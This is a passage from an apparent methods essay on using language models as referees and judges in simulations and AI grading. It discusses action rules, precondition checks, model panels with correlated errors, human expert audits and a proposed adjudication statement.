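A researcher can also write rules for what each action does and have the model apply them. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) does this for simulated iPhone tasks. Each scenario file lists the available actions and their effects. For instance, switching on mono audio pauses the podcast. The model that simulates the phone can read these rules but not the criteria for grading the agent, so it can't use those criteria to steer the agent towards a pass.

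Sirdeshmukh and Wetter call this model a deterministic executor, but their measurements show some variation. They repeated identical actions in 55 test scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 gave exactly the same feedback and changes 93.3 per cent of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 85.2 per cent and GPT-5 83.6 per cent. These figures aren't comparable with Epstein's noise floors, because a trivial change of wording counts as a failure here. The main text quotes 98.6 per cent for Claude, from a looser measure of whether the same type of action always alters the same set of variables.

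If the effects of each action are fully written down, ordinary code could apply them without variation. The model is more useful for working out which listed action a player means. For example, it could translate "I slip the clerk a tenner" into a bribe of ten pounds, and code could then apply the effects. The translation can be wrong, but a reader can check it against the player's text much more easily than they could check an open-ended ruling.

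### Actions nobody foresaw

Strict rules can exclude the actions that make an open-ended simulation worth running. *Creating Hybrid Interactive Narrative Systems with LLM* (2026) tests story systems with 100 simulated sessions per design. In each session, a model plays the hunter in Little Red Riding Hood and can type any command. If the hunter kills the wolf too soon, the planned events can't happen and the story reaches a dead end. A system could forbid killing the wolf early, but then the sessions would no longer test what the hunter chooses to do.

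Policy simulations have the same problem. People may respond to a new tax by putting their business in a cousin's name, and if the list of actions doesn't include this, the simulation will overestimate tax revenue. Hu and colleagues argue that language models handle unexpected inputs better than rule-based simulators do.

One compromise is to let code enforce only hard limits, such as the amount of money a player has, and send every unlisted action to the referee. The researcher should count these actions and check whether the finding holds without them. To test the trade-off in AI grading, Epstein proposes planting legitimate behaviour that the rules don't mention, making the rules more specific in stages, and measuring how much of that behaviour the judges still recognise. He expects judges to agree with one another more but recognise less of it as the rules become more specific, though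 he hasn't run the test.

### Stating the preconditions first

A remedy that takes less compute is to have the referee write one sentence on whether an action's requirements hold before it predicts the result. For example, a player must be standing at a shelf to take a mug from it. Chen and Chen tested this in the household game ALFWorld, where it added no extra model calls.

| Model | Impossible actions predicted to work, plain prompt | Same, after a precondition check | Change in correct decisions with the check, compared with no prediction |
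|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 32% | −0.4 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 25% | 11% | +1.3 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 27% | 3% | −0.2 points |

The predictions became much more accurate, but the decisions hardly changed. Only Qwen chose better moves, and only slightly. Over 134 whole games, Qwen won 89.6 per cent with the check and 90.3 per cent with ordinary predictions, a difference of one game. Accurate information could have helped, since showing the models the true results raised correct decisions by 8 to 11 points. Chen and Chen attribute the small effect on decisions to the two larger models mostly spotting impossible actions that they were already avoiding.

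This matters less for a referee, because its prediction becomes the outcome whether or not it would have improved anyone's choice. But wrongful rejections also become outcomes. With the check, Llama rejected a quarter of the possible actions. In a game where nine actions in ten are possible, it would wrongly block more than 20 of every 100 actions while preventing only about 5 false successes. The larger models seem better suited to the check, but a researcher should measure both kinds of error before adopting it.

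A precondition check also misses actions that are possible but cause trouble later. Lu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 plan meals in their coded kitchen. When the model received the updated state after every step, impossible steps fell from 1.75 to 0.06 per plan, but hidden failures, such as cutting salad on a board used for raw chicken, rose from 1.11 to 1.98. Prompting the model to look for hazards before each step, without any feedback, cut hidden failures to 0.55. GPT-5.4 was planning rather than refereeing, but a referee that checks only whether a step is possible would presumably miss the same failures, so the referee should also list what each action will change.

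### Hiding secrets and rhetoric

Some biases depend on information that the referee doesn't need. A separate model, or a person, can reduce each action to a standard form that states who does what, to whom, and with which resources. The referee then rules only on the standard form. Code can check the player's factual claims against the records, so a climber who claims to have a rope gets credit for it only if the records list one.

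None of the referee experiments described here tested this remedy. Chen and colleagues' results suggest how much it could help, because the models waived far fewer required rolls when the wording was neutral. A perfect rewriter would reduce waived rolls to that rate for every action, but a real one reads the same rhetoric and may pass some of it on. Researchers should therefore give it several wordings of the same action and check that the results match. The method suits jumps and purchases better than speeches, where the wording is part of the action.

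The referee may need players' secrets to make rulings, but not to write the observations sent to players. A separate call can write each player's observation using only what that player could perceive, which adds one call per player per turn. The referee's prompt can also omit the researcher's hypothesis and the run's experimental condition, since the referee needs neither and omitting them requires no extra calls.

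### Panels

Epstein's panel consisted of Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.6. Each model received the free referee's prompt and ruled without seeing the others' answers. On one action, their difficulties and modifiers gave chances of success of 50, 65, 65 and 75 per cent. The difficulties alone, 14, 11, 17 and 12, make the disagreement look wider. The panel uses the median chance, here 65 per cent.

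The panel changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures, a net gain of only 8 successes. Single free referees changed 38 to 47, so the panel was no closer to the rulebook than they were, though it used four times as many calls. Epstein ran the panel only once, so we don't know how many of the 40 changes were noise, or whether a panel is steadier than one referee.

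When Epstein dropped one member and took the median of the other three, 3.8 per cent of outcomes changed. No single model dominated the panel, but dropping a member is a weaker test than replacing one. It reuses the other three members' existing rulings, so it includes none of the noise of a new run. The median of four estimates lies halfway between the middle two, and dropping a member can only move it to one of those two, while a new member can move it further. In the example, dropping any member leaves the median at 65 per cent, but replacing the model that gave 50 with one that gives 80 raises it to 70. Epstein agrees that swapping in a fifth model would be the fair test but hasn't run it.

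He had hoped that disagreement within the panel would identify fragile rulings, but the correlation between the spread of the estimates and whether the outcome changed was 0.02. An outcome counted as changed if it differed from the rulebook, so the spread might still predict which rulings would change if the panel ruled again.

The panel members could also abstain. Epstein counted a ruling as "not sure" if the model put its confidence below 0.4, but this never happened in 1,511 rulings, and the lowest confidence was 0.56. Researchers may therefore be unable to rely on a referee to flag its own doubtful rulings.

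Agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right, because they often make the same mistakes. The usual measure is the number of independent votes that a panel is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9 per cent of the time, and the best single judge matched or beat the panel on all three sets of sentences.

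Stronger models don't solve this. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two chatbot answers. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes. Adding weaker open models to a larger group of strong ones doubled the number of effective votes, but the mixed panel was slightly less accurate than the original three models alone.

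These studies concern judges, but Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in referees, where the same wording worked best against 17 of their 22 models. If every member of a panel accepts plausible nonsense, taking the median won't correct the error. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted answers to find shared mistakes. For most simulations, people would have to supply those answers.

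### Audits by human experts

Epstein plans to have two wargamers rule on 40 of the logged actions without seeing the models' rulings. This is the only test he proposes that could show whether the referees are too generous.

A sample of forty rulings can reveal a large problem but not a subtle one. If the experts disagree with the referee on 4 of the 40, the true disagreement rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 per cent. If the sample is split between two experimental conditions, it is far too small to show that the referee is more lenient in one of them, unless the difference is extreme. The experts should therefore estimate each action's chance of success, which gives more information than a pass or fail. They should also review actions from every condition without being told which condition each came from, starting with the rulings that the finding depends on. Using two experts shows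 how much people disagree with each other, which is the fair standard for judging the model.

*Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (2026) reports that human adjudicators made 15 to 22 rulings an hour. At roughly that rate, each expert would need two to three hours to make 40 rulings and 17 to 25 hours to rule on all 378 of Epstein's actions. The paper also compared 500 rulings by the developers' own wargaming system with those of three people, and found that the system agreed with the people about as much as they agreed with one another. This is weak evidence about other referees because the developers were testing their own product. Auditing a few hundred rulings is feasible for a study whose conclusions matter, and it could provide the separate error rates for each condition that a statistical correction needs.

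### The adjudication statement

Epstein proposes that anyone who publishes AI-judged results include a short statement with eight items. He wrote it for AI grading, but it fits simulations with small changes:

1. The method. How the referee makes its rulings, how far it may depart from the rules, whether it may abstain, and what happens if it does. Epstein puts this first because the method determined how often his referees disagreed with themselves.
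2. The referee. The exact model version, provider, temperature, length limit, reasoning setting and harness, and how the software handles refusals and unreadable answers. "We used a strong model" isn't enough for anyone to repeat the study.
3. The instructions. The full text, and the order in which the referee received the actions. In a simulation, an early ruling can affect a later one.
4. Agreement. For a panel, how often its members agreed, and how the researcher counted ties and abstentions. For a single referee, the share of rulings that change when a model from another developer takes over.
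5. The referee's share. How much of the variation in results, or of the final score, comes from the referee rather than from code.
6. The human audit. How many rulings people checked, who the people were, and how often they disagreed with the referee.
7. The count behind each conclusion. The number of rulings that each main finding rests on.
8. The noise floor. This is the only item that takes a repeat run.

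When Epstein filled in the statement for his own experiment, he had no record of the model versions or temperatures, and no human audit to report. These omissions are easy to make, and the missing versions and temperatures cannot be recovered afterwards.

For a multi-agent simulation, two more items would help: what the referee could see (including whether it saw players' secrets, their arguments and the experimental condition), and whether the main finding held when the whole simulation was rerun under a different referee. Item 4 can't replace the rerun, because two referees may disagree on many rulings and still produce the same finding, while a single early disagreement may change the course of the simulation.
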